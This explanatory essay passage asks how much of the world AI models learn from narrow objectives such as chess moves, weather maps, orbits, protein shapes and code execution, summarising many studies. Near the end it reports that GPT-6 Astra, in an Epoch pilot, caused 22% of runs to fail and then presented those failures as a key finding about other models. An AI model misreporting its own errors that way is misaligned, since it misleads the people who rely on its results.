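Balogh and Jelasity also trained half of the networks to report the board along with the next move. With enough games, these networks reported almost every square correctly, yet they broke the rules about as often as the others. An attack that chose moves to make the reported board as wrong as possible was also fairly weak. They conclude that the readable board has little influence on the predicted moves, which seems to contradict the Othello experiments. But their probes read only the last layer, after nearly all of the network's computation is done. Li and colleagues got their best results by changing the board representation from the middle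 layers onwards. A chess network might use a board representation in its middle layers and keep only an unused copy in the last layer, and these experiments would not detect that use.

### Training on the board itself

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) used 10 million human games to train a network on the board directly, rather than indirectly through predicting moves. After every move, the network had to give the contents of all 64 squares and 11 other facts, such as whose turn it was and who could still castle. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 items were right. It was unclear whether the network would learn to update the board correctly in any legal game.

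On new human games, the largest networks gave the exact state between 99.95% and 99.99% of the time. On random games cut to the same lengths, they did so 96.6% to 99.0% of the time, so errors were many times more common. On random games left at their natural length, the best network managed about 80%, and one that had scored 98.7% on the shortened games fell to 61%. The 75 items include move counters, so some of the errors on full-length games may only mean that a counter had passed the values common in human games, but this doesn't explain the errors on the shortened games.

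This objective requires the complete state after every move, so the errors can't come from the objective requiring too little. The range of games in the training data matters, and so does the type of network. Walker and Lyons compared transformers, which look back over the whole list of moves, with recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each move. With the same objective and the same games, the recurrent networks did much better at the two smallest sizes.

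A network can fail because it has lost track of the position or because it doesn't know how the pieces move. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, isolated knowledge of the rules by giving their network the board as input. They trained it on over 500 million positions to copy the move that Stockfish, a leading chess program, ranked best. They left out of the training data every position with pieces that a player can only get by promoting a pawn, such as a third queen, and then tested the network on positions with those pieces.

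The network's moves were all legal on ordinary positions, 97% legal with extra pieces, and 96% to 97% legal when the back row started in a random order. Even on bizarre boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90% were legal. The training data never labelled a move as illegal and showed at most one good move per position. The network therefore seems to have learned how each type of piece moves and to apply this to new arrangements, which is what "compositionality" in the paper's title refers to. On 1,000 unusual puzzles it made four illegal moves, each time moving a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. Whether such a move is legal depends on the positions of several pieces at once.

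The model's skill carried over to unusual positions less well than its knowledge of the rules did. It chose Stockfish's top move in 56% of ordinary test positions, 30% of those with extra pieces and 2% of those with many knights. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of its moves were legal, but it finished last in a tournament against five weakened versions of a chess program.

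Mészáros and colleagues view chess networks more favourably than Balogh and Jelasity do, but the two papers' results are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Mészáros and colleagues tested a network that didn't have to remember the position, and they didn't choose the test boards to cause mistakes. They also scored individual moves, while Balogh and Jelasity scored whole games. If 97% of a network's moves are legal and its errors are independent, it will make at least one illegal move in about 70% of games where it has to move 40 times.

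These results suggest that the models are highly accurate on games like those in training and less accurate on other games, even when the rules are the same. The models do worse than a short program that applies the rules, but far better than the shortcuts that ignore the board could do.

### More than one game

Each of these networks learned a single game or city. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once to test whether they would learn two separate models. One pair combined standard Othello with a variant in which only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the list isn't labelled with the game it comes from.

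The networks represented both games in nearly the same way. Chawla and colleagues could change a disc in the network's representation of one game almost as effectively using directions found for the other. A small set of components in the fourth and fifth layers dealt with the squares on which the two games might disagree. On ambiguous move lists, 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game went to moves legal in the standard game. Adjusting those components could raise this share to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

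A second pair combined Othello with a variant that removes trapped discs and lets players move next to any of their own discs. Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 of 20 million random games of this variant to still be legal Othello at the tenth move. On long move lists that were legal in both games, a probe could read the Othello board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. The network thus kept accurate representations of both boards only where the training data often made both useful.

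Adding a second game to the training data led models to learn a board representation shared by both games, which is a modest kind of generality. Chawla and colleagues tested only pairs of similar games, with equal amounts of data from each. Yuan and Søgaard compared models pretrained on ordinary text with models trained from scratch and found that pretraining often made Othello harder to learn. After training on the championship games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 13.6% of the time with pretraining and 5.6% without it.

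Human games contain a little information about the world beyond the board. Karvonen reported in 2024 that a network trained to predict human chess games also represents how strong the players are, which helps it predict moves because weak players make different mistakes from strong ones. Random games contain no such information because no person chose the moves. Even human games reveal very little about people apart from how they play chess. None of these networks is general, and Walker and Lyons warn against treating success on their test as evidence of a general ability to model the world, because chess has fixed rules, no chance events and no hidden information.

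## Do models that forecast weather learn the physics of the atmosphere?

A weather model starts with a detailed map of the atmosphere, which is already close to the full state, whereas a network trained on Othello moves has to infer the board from the moves. The weather model has to learn the transition function, the rule that turns today's weather into tomorrow's. Physicists know most of that rule as equations for the movement of air, heat and water vapour, so researchers can check whether a model trained only on past weather behaves as the equations require.

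*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, a Google DeepMind network of the same name. It covers the globe with 1,038,240 grid points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 227 numbers, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere. The network takes the maps for now and six hours ago and predicts the map for six hours ahead. That prediction becomes the current map for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, which run in under a minute.

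Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by ECMWF, the European forecasting centre. Those years contain about 57,000 maps, one every six hours. The loss was the average squared difference between the predicted map and the ERA5 map, at first for one step and later over as many as 12 steps, or three days. Neither the network nor the loss contains any equation of physics, but ECMWF makes ERA5 by fitting a physics-based model to observations, so GraphCast may have learned some physics indirectly from that model.

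Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast, which a supercomputer calculates from the equations of atmospheric physics. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is).

### Why squared error produces blurry forecasts

Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with a wind of 40 metres per second in the town it hits and calm in the other. A forecast that picks one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 40 in both towns, so its average squared error is 1,600 / 2 = 800. A forecast of 20 in both towns is always wrong by 20, so its squared error is 400. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours a forecast of half-strength winds in both towns, even though the storm can hit only one.

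In general, if Y is the outcome and f the forecast, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)²,

which is lowest when f is the average outcome. Lam and colleagues found that training over more steps improved GraphCast's longer forecasts but also made them blurrier. To check that blurring was not the only reason for its success, they blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error. GraphCast still won on 88% of the comparisons.

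The leading models of 2026 instead produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible next map. Its successor FGN, the basis of the company's WeatherNext 2, trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble and y is the outcome, then

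CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

and lower is better. The first term penalises error and the second rewards spread. For either town, an ensemble in which half the forecasts give 40 and half give 0 scores 20 − 10 = 10 on average. An ensemble that always gives 20 scores 20, as does one that always gives 40. The blurry forecast has lost its advantage.

This score is calculated separately for each place, so an ensemble can score well even if it combines weather across places unrealistically. An ensemble would do equally well if half of its forecasts had storms in both towns and the other half had none. Ferran Alet and colleagues, who introduced FGN in 2025, found that it nevertheless produces realistic combinations of weather across places, so the score alone does not explain what the network learned. They attribute the realistic combinations to FGN's design, in which each forecast uses one short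 list of random numbers for the whole globe.

Researchers now also use such scores to compare models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature forecasts over land for 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) 25% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and an operational version of GenCast had one 17% lower. Statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble's usual errors lowered its CRPS by 14%.

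### Weather that never happened

A good score on ordinary weather could come from a good memory for weather patterns. To test for physics, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Huawei's Pangu-Weather conditions unlike any in its training data. They started from the average atmosphere for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network N would change this map, so they subtracted that change at every step:

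x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − (N(x̄) − x̄).

The average atmosphere then stays constant, so any change comes from a disturbance the researchers add. In all four experiments, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards from its source, much as theory predicts. The researchers had expected it to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevents that.

In the hardest experiment, Hakim and Masanam created a region of low pressure over the North Pacific with no wind around it. Outside the tropics, wind normally circles a low because the Earth's rotation deflects the air flowing towards it. Pangu-Weather predicted that after one hour air would be moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, and the low had weakened. When they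 moved the low to the equator, where the deflection vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

In another experiment, the researchers added weak areas of low pressure over the tropical Atlantic to the summer conditions they gave Pangu-Weather. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below their surroundings did not grow, while stronger ones became hurricanes. One of the stronger ones decayed when the researchers removed all water vapour from the air. Hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour, a process that Pangu-Weather has no explicit rule for.

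These are good out-of-distribution tests because a program that looked for similar past maps would have found none. The agreement is mostly in the patterns, though, because Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. The forecasts also jumped when they switched between Pangu-Weather's four networks, which take steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so the networks had learned slightly different approximations of the same physics.

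### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

In the real atmosphere, very small errors grow faster than large ones. They start in storm clouds, spread to larger weather systems and eventually make the forecast useless. This is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits forecasts to about two weeks, however accurate the starting map is.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up to their study of Pangu-Weather, tested six AI models alongside ICON, a physics-based model. Each model made forecasts from five starting maps that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In ICON's most detailed version, the energy of the differences between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, it grew no faster than it does for large errors. Taken literally,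 these two models imply that better starting maps could extend forecasts indefinitely, whereas ICON implied a limit of 12 to 13 days.

GraphCast, GenCast and two other models showed faster early growth, but this growth had no connection with rain. In two of the four, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, so in those two it came from numerical noise. None of the six models passed all the tests in a physically consistent way.

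Selz and Craig mainly blame the training data. Estimates of the atmosphere's state contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences they tested, so the data cannot show how such small differences grow. They also note that a squared-error loss encourages similar forecasts from similar starting maps.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested these explanations on Lorenz 96, a set of equations with 8 slow variables that represent large weather systems and 256 fast ones that represent small-scale processes. They trained networks with the same design and squared-error loss on different amounts of the data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step of the simulation showed something close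 to it, but their errors on the slow variables were about seven times larger. Because all the networks used the same loss, averaging cannot be the main reason the butterfly effect was missing.

They also trained networks to run weather backwards. On ERA5, the network's predictions stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The equations of physics fail almost immediately when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase the details that a calculation would need to recover. The networks had learned how coarse maps change, which is smoother and more reversible than how the real atmosphere changes. With complete data in Lorenz 96, the networks could no longer run backwards.

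More realistic physics can even lower a model's score. Pangu-Weather's 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In its one-hour network, small errors grow more realistically, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of the loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But an objective that scores large weather systems a few days ahead does not require a model to reproduce the butterfly effect.

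### Hurricanes left out of the training data

Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were unfamiliar but mild. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether networks could forecast extreme weather that was missing from their training data. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little compute to train. From one training set they deleted every map in which the pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which removed nearly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The deleted maps made up a quarter of the data, so for comparison they made another set by deleting a random quarter of the maps but keeping the strong cyclones. They then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached category 5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

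Networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. In forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the cyclone was already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They forecast ordinary global weather, and even the cyclones' paths, about as well as the other networks, so their average scores did not reveal that they would fail on the most dangerous storms.

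The training data still included storms with equally low pressure from outside the tropics, but they did not help. The same equations describe both kinds of storm, but different processes drive them, and the network had apparently learned each kind separately.

The networks did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They predicted intensification in the ocean whose strong cyclones had been removed, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 Western Pacific cyclones, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. A network can therefore apply what it learns about cyclones in one ocean to another, even though the input reveals the location.

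Sun and colleagues also checked a law that holds in strong cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the circling wind, g gravity and f the effect of the Earth's rotation. The inward push of the pressure balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 obey this law, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. Training on strong cyclones made the networks much better at forecasting how strong a cyclone would become, but no better at reproducing this balance.

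### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested more advanced models for the same weakness. The researchers collected cases from 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month, including 162,751 heat records. HRES had smaller errors on these cases than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Fuxi, at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft limit on how extreme their forecasts could be. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a general problem with extrapolation.

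Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair. The three AI models were trained to minimize average error, so they forecast something close to the average outcome, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome, which may be extreme. If the plausible temperatures for tomorrow average 37 degrees and the day reaches 41, even a perfect forecast of the average is 4 degrees too low. Testing only on days that broke heat records selects days when such a forecast was too low. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and found that HRES also did better on cases selected because the *forecast* broke a record, but that does not remove the difference between forecasting an average and forecasting one possible outcome.

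*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoids the problem by judging each model on the best probability forecast that could be derived from its single forecasts. On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time considered. GraphCast's forecasts contained more information about extremes than one would expect from their muted values.

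Wessel and colleagues' own test used models that forecast probabilities directly. In 2022, between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller when measured against weather stations, at 62% to 63% for the ensemble and 50% to 52% for WeatherNext 2. When Wessel and colleagues took ERA5 as the truth, the AI models' advantage became inconsistent. Statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to between 9% and 16%. Many of the misses therefore came from correctable bias and are not evidence that the AI models had learned more about the atmosphere. The corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities of a record.

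The AI models' advantage extends to hurricanes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones and found that the two operational ones outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than they did globally. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that WeatherNext can give an extra day of warning.

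These results are consistent with those of Sun and colleagues. A temperature of 40 degrees was a record for London in July 2022, but it is ordinary in many hotter places, so a network has plenty of examples to learn from. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole world. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failures beyond the training data.

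### What researchers find inside the models

MacMillan and Ouellette looked for physical concepts inside GraphCast in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents one layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Some patterns matched phenomena such as tropical cyclones and sea ice. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) applies a more flexible version of the method and calls its results the strongest evidence yet that physical abstractions emerge in such models.

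A pattern inside GraphCast that appears wherever there is a cyclone is weak evidence by itself, because the input map already includes the low pressure and strong winds there. Changing the pattern is a better test. When MacMillan and Ouellette adjusted it, the forecast hurricanes changed in physically sensible ways, so GraphCast uses the pattern in its forecasts.

### Orbits without Newton's law

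The motion of planets is a simpler test case because it follows a single short formula, Newton's law of gravity. The force between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' next positions in simulated solar systems, then tested whether it had learned this law.

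In their method, the inductive bias probe, researchers fit a trained network separately to many small, artificial datasets that are consistent with a proposed world model, then examine how it extends each pattern to new cases. A network that represents the state of a solar system should give similar answers for similar states. The transformer predicted orbits very accurately but failed this test. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict forces, the formula that best described its answers was not Newton's and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

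The objective explains much of this. If Δ is the time between observations, a planet's next position is approximately

x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) + aΔ²,

so an accurate predictor must in effect know the acceleration, a. But it can get this from the shape of the orbit so far. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. As long as the planets barely affect each other, Kepler's description is enough for a perfect score. The probe also has a limitation, since a network might contain the right information in a form that a little extra training cannot easily use.

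### Proteins and the patterns of evolution

A similar question applies to models that predict protein shapes. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape depends on physical forces. But related proteins have similar shapes, so a model can often predict a protein's shape by recognising its family.

Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) tested co-folding models, which predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. In the pocket where the molecule normally binds, they replaced the amino acids with tiny ones that could not hold the molecule or bulky ones that filled the space. The models, including AlphaFold 3, often still put the molecule in the pocket. They seem to have learned a shortcut, as natural proteins seldom have a familiar pocket that no longer works, and training therefore does little to penalize a model that ignores the forces.

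James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) found evidence on the other side. They gave candidate protein shapes to the earlier AlphaFold 2, without information about related proteins, and its confidence was a good guide to which shapes were closest to the real ones. They concluded that it had learned an approximation of the energy that determines folding, and that it used information about related proteins mainly to find a good starting point.

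### How much physics the forecast requires

Resemblance to known examples is much less useful in weather forecasting, because the whole atmosphere almost never repeats itself. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that forecasting from close matches in the past would need about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models do well with about 40 years. They can only do this by learning how weather changes locally and combining what they have learned across the globe, so the training objective requires them to learn a good deal of the atmosphere's real dynamics. Learning local patterns also explains why knowledge of cyclones carries over between oceans, since training favors reusing what works in one place in another.

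However, the objective doesn't require a network to learn the underlying equations. A network can score well with separate approximations for hurricanes and winter storms, and with winds that break a balance law near the centre of a cyclone. It also doesn't have to learn about anything outside physics. People affect the maps slightly, for example by building cities that warm the air, but the network only has to capture that the air there is warmer.

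A harder forecasting task would make a network learn more about the atmosphere, but not about the rest of the world. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a network that forecasts in real time directly from observations, without first receiving a map of the atmosphere. Like Othello-GPT, it has to infer the state itself, but that state still includes only the atmosphere.

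## How much of the world does writing code require a model to know?

A weather model only has to deal with one physical system. Computer code has exact rules, as a board game does, but people write programs about tax, hospitals and everything else. "Writing code" can also refer to any of these training objectives:

- predicting the next token of source code, the text that programmers write
- predicting what a program will do when it runs
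- delivering software that meets a person's request

They require different knowledge, as this simplified calculator for UK income tax shows:

```python
def tax(income):
    if income <= 12570:
        return 0
    return (income - 12570) * 0.2
```

A simple UK tax calculator might define `tax(income)` as 20% of any income above 12570. A model predicting the text of this code is more likely to predict 12570 correctly if it knows that most people in the UK pay no tax on the first £12,570 they earn. A model that is given the code and predicts what `tax(20000)` returns needs only arithmetic, which gives 1,486. If the programmer had mistyped 12570 as 21570, the right prediction would be 0, and knowing the real allowance would not help. Someone who asks for a tax calculator wants the correct tax, so the developer also has to know that higher earners pay higher rates and that Scotland sets its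 own rates.

Predicting execution therefore requires the least knowledge of the outside world, although it can require the most exact calculation.

### Which values a predictor has to track

Programmers often write tests alongside their code. In this example, the last line stops the program with an error unless the function returns 40:

```python
def f():
    a = 3
    b = a + 4
    a = b - 2
    c = a * b
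    b = 0
    return a + c

assert f() == 40
```

To predict the "40", a model has to work out how the variables change:

| After the line | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a = 3` | 3 | | |
| `b = a + 4` | 3 | 7 | |
| `a = b - 2` | 5 | 7 | |
| `c = a * b` | 5 | 7 | 35 |
| `b = 0` | 5 | 0 | 35 |

The model needs the value 7 for b until it has worked out a and c, and it never needs the final 0. Elsewhere in the program, the values hardly matter. After `return a +`, b and c are both plausible guesses because they are the names of variables. The values give a few hints, since a competent programmer would not write `return a / b` when b is zero. But a model can predict most source code fairly well from names, layout and common habits, and it needs the program's state mainly where the text records a result.

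### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, created a task in which the state matters throughout. Their programs steer a robot called Karel around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Each program is a list of operations without loops or conditions. The possible operations are moving forward, turning left, turning right, putting down a marker and picking one up.

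Jin and Rinard trained a transformer solely to predict the next token in 500,000 texts. Each text contained five starting grids, the five grids that a robot-control program turned them into, and then the program. The texts never showed the intermediate grids, but to choose the next operation well, a network halfway through writing a program has to track where the robot is. The example grids create this requirement, because without them each text would be a random list of operations, and no predictor could do much better than guess.

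The trained network wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time when given new grids. The training programs all had six to ten operations, but the test also included shorter ones, which the network could not have memorised.

Jin and Rinard then ran each program one operation at a time and trained probes to read three facts from the network's internal activity as it wrote: which way the robot was facing, how far it was from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They combined the probes' accuracy on these facts into one score.

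For the first half of training, about 10% of the network's programs were correct. At one point it answered every request with the same nine operations, each of which picked up a marker. In the next quarter its programs became more varied, and 25% were correct by the end of that quarter. In the last quarter the share rose to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose too. Over the second half of training, the simplest probe's score accounted for 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs. The network's loss on the program text kept improving at the same rate as before, so the jump did not show up in the loss.

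However, the probes might have run the programs themselves, using a stored record of the starting grids and the operations so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations meant, calculated where the robot would have gone under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the results from the same internal activity. If the activity were only a record of the text, the new probes should do as well as the original ones. One set of rules swapped left and right, and another reassigned all five operations so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward.

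| Probe | True rules | Left and right swapped | All operations reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents the true states. The lower scores support this, but less strongly than they seem to. Handling markers doesn't affect any of the three facts under the true rules, but every operation affects at least one under the reassigned rules, which probably makes the facts harder to work out from a record of the text. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and it lowered the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The network's input also included the final grids, which may help a probe only under the true rules.

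Jin and Rinard also did not change the network's representation of the robot's position to see whether the network would write a different program. Li and colleagues ran the equivalent test on Othello-GPT, so there is better evidence that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board than that this network uses its representation of the grid.

### Training on what programs do

Developers can also include the states in the training data. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduced Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model. Meta's team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables before and after each line. The model learned to predict these records, called execution traces, from the source code. For the function `f` above, the trace is essentially the table of a, b and c, with an ellipsis wherever a value stays the same.

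This objective trains a world model in the strong sense, where the variables are the state and each line of code is an action. That world is small because the traces leave out global variables and any effects outside the program, such as changes to a file.

Other training data covered more of that outside environment. The team collected 3 million records of AI agents trying to fix software, and trained the model to predict the computer's responses as well as the agents' commands. The team kept the failed attempts because it wanted the model to learn how the environment behaves.

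The final model scored 94.3% on the part of CruxEval that asks for the output of short Python functions. The score doesn't show how much the traces helped, because the model also had a lot of other training, including reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

No model can predict execution perfectly, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell whether another program will finish. But as with Go, the difficulty comes from the length of the calculation. A predictor needs facts about the outside world only when the program depends on them, such as when the program reads a web page or checks the date.

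Two papers from 2026 build on Meta's model. *Debugging Code World Models* found that such models fail on real code mainly because the traces of long-running programs use up the context window and because the models handle string variables poorly. In a test with a long series of swaps, most errors came from predicting the wrong next command. When given the correct commands, the model tracked the state accurately over many steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* describes models trained to skip to a chosen line or to infer an earlier state from a later one. Some were small models trained from scratch, which suggests that predicting execution doesn't require training on general text.

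Meta's team expected that knowing what programs do would help a model write them. *Do Code Semantics Help?*, a 2025 study by Jian Wang and colleagues, casts some doubt on this. They added execution traces to the examples used for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) and to the input that models received when solving problems, and found little benefit from either. Meta's model learned from far more traces at an earlier stage of training, so the two results may not conflict.

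### Does code improve other abilities?

If learning to predict code teaches a model to track states in general, it should also help with tasks that don't involve programming. Researchers have tested this by varying the amount of code in models' training data.

In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and code. Including code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on knowledge of the world, compared with pretraining on text alone. But knowledge scores fell as the share of code increased, and models pretrained on code alone did much worse.

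When the amount of training data is fixed, a model given more code also gets less ordinary text, so either change could explain a difference in performance. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore tested both replacing text with code and adding code while keeping all the text. More code helped with arithmetic and with tasks that have structured answers, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could harm performance on tasks about grammar or facts about the world.

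The best evidence that training on code teaches models to track state comes from Najoung Kim, Sebastian Schuster and Shubham Toshniwal (2024). They gave models a plain English description of what several boxes contained, followed by a series of changes, such as moving everything in Box 1 to Box 2, and asked what a box now contained. They compared models with versions of the same models that had additional training on code, and the additional code clearly helped. Additional training on mathematics had no consistent benefit, so the improvement from code was probably not just due to more training.

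Later studies differ on what models gain from code. *CodeI/O* (2025) trained models to predict the inputs and outputs of programs while explaining their reasoning in words, and reported modest average gains on reasoning tasks, including some unrelated to programming. But in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Abdul Waheed and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on deliberately damaged code. Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, and even misleading code remained competitive as long as it still looked regular. This suggests that the benefit doesn't come mainly from learning what programs do.

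Some of the benefit of pretraining on code may just be familiarity with a format. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) offers this as an explanation for why small models pretrained on a lot of code are better at tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. Tool calls consist largely of brackets, quotation marks, colons and short names, which are common in code and rare in prose. Code also provides a huge number of examples in which every bracket closes and every name comes before its value. Learning these patterns would not require any knowledge of what the other program does.

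The benefits of training on code are clearest for tasks that resemble code, either because the answer has a strict format or because the model has to keep track of explicit changes. There is little evidence that code can replace ordinary text as a source of facts about the world.

### Software for other people

A request for software can be about anything, just as a text to translate can, so the AI-completeness arguments apply to the hardest requests. Suppose a hospital ward asks for a program that reminds nurses to give a patient a drug every eight hours. A program that adds eight hours to the time of the last dose would pass a simple test. A good developer would also ask what should happen when a dose is late, when the patient is in surgery, or when the clocks go back. To think of these questions, the developer needs knowledge that is in neither the request nor the rules of Python.

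Developers rarely train a model on whether the ward was satisfied, because that is slow and expensive to measure. They often use automatic tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 real problems from Python projects and counts a solution as correct if the project's tests pass. Code World Model solved 65.8% of these when it could generate several solutions and submit one. This objective requires only the knowledge needed to pass the tests. If no test covers the night when the clocks change, a model can pass without handling it correctly.

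Performance at real work varies between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed work for the company's researchers without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs trained models and serves them to users. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and their rate on tasks that would take four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

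The agents probably struggle with code that serves models because their knowledge is not accurate enough, rather than because it is too narrow. Such code has to run fast on particular chips, handle many requests at once and fit into a large existing system, but it has little to do with tax or hospitals, so knowledge of the wider world does not explain the gap between 79% and 25%.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on a wider variety of its employees' work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding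 about those models' abilities. The code did what GPT-6 Astra wrote it to do, but GPT-6 Astra was wrong about what the experiment was measuring.

When asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into it, even though it had many examples to follow. But it usually made an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it.

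*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Models with similar scores on well-defined tests can therefore differ greatly in open-ended work.

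These models know far more about tax law and medicine than most programmers do, so a lack of general knowledge is unlikely to explain such failures. Employees also know things nobody has written down, such as what their readers find confusing and which results would look suspicious to a colleague. A request for software can depend on such knowledge as easily as on published facts.

### Code without general text

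Today's coding models are first trained on general text, so their success does not show how much a model would learn about the world from code alone. A model that writes good hospital software may have learned about hospitals from medical articles, and may have learned mostly how to write Python from code.

An older experiment comes closer to separating the two. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained Codex on Python files from GitHub. They tested it by having it write short functions, each from a sentence or two of English. Starting from the general language model GPT-3 made training faster but did not improve the final results, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

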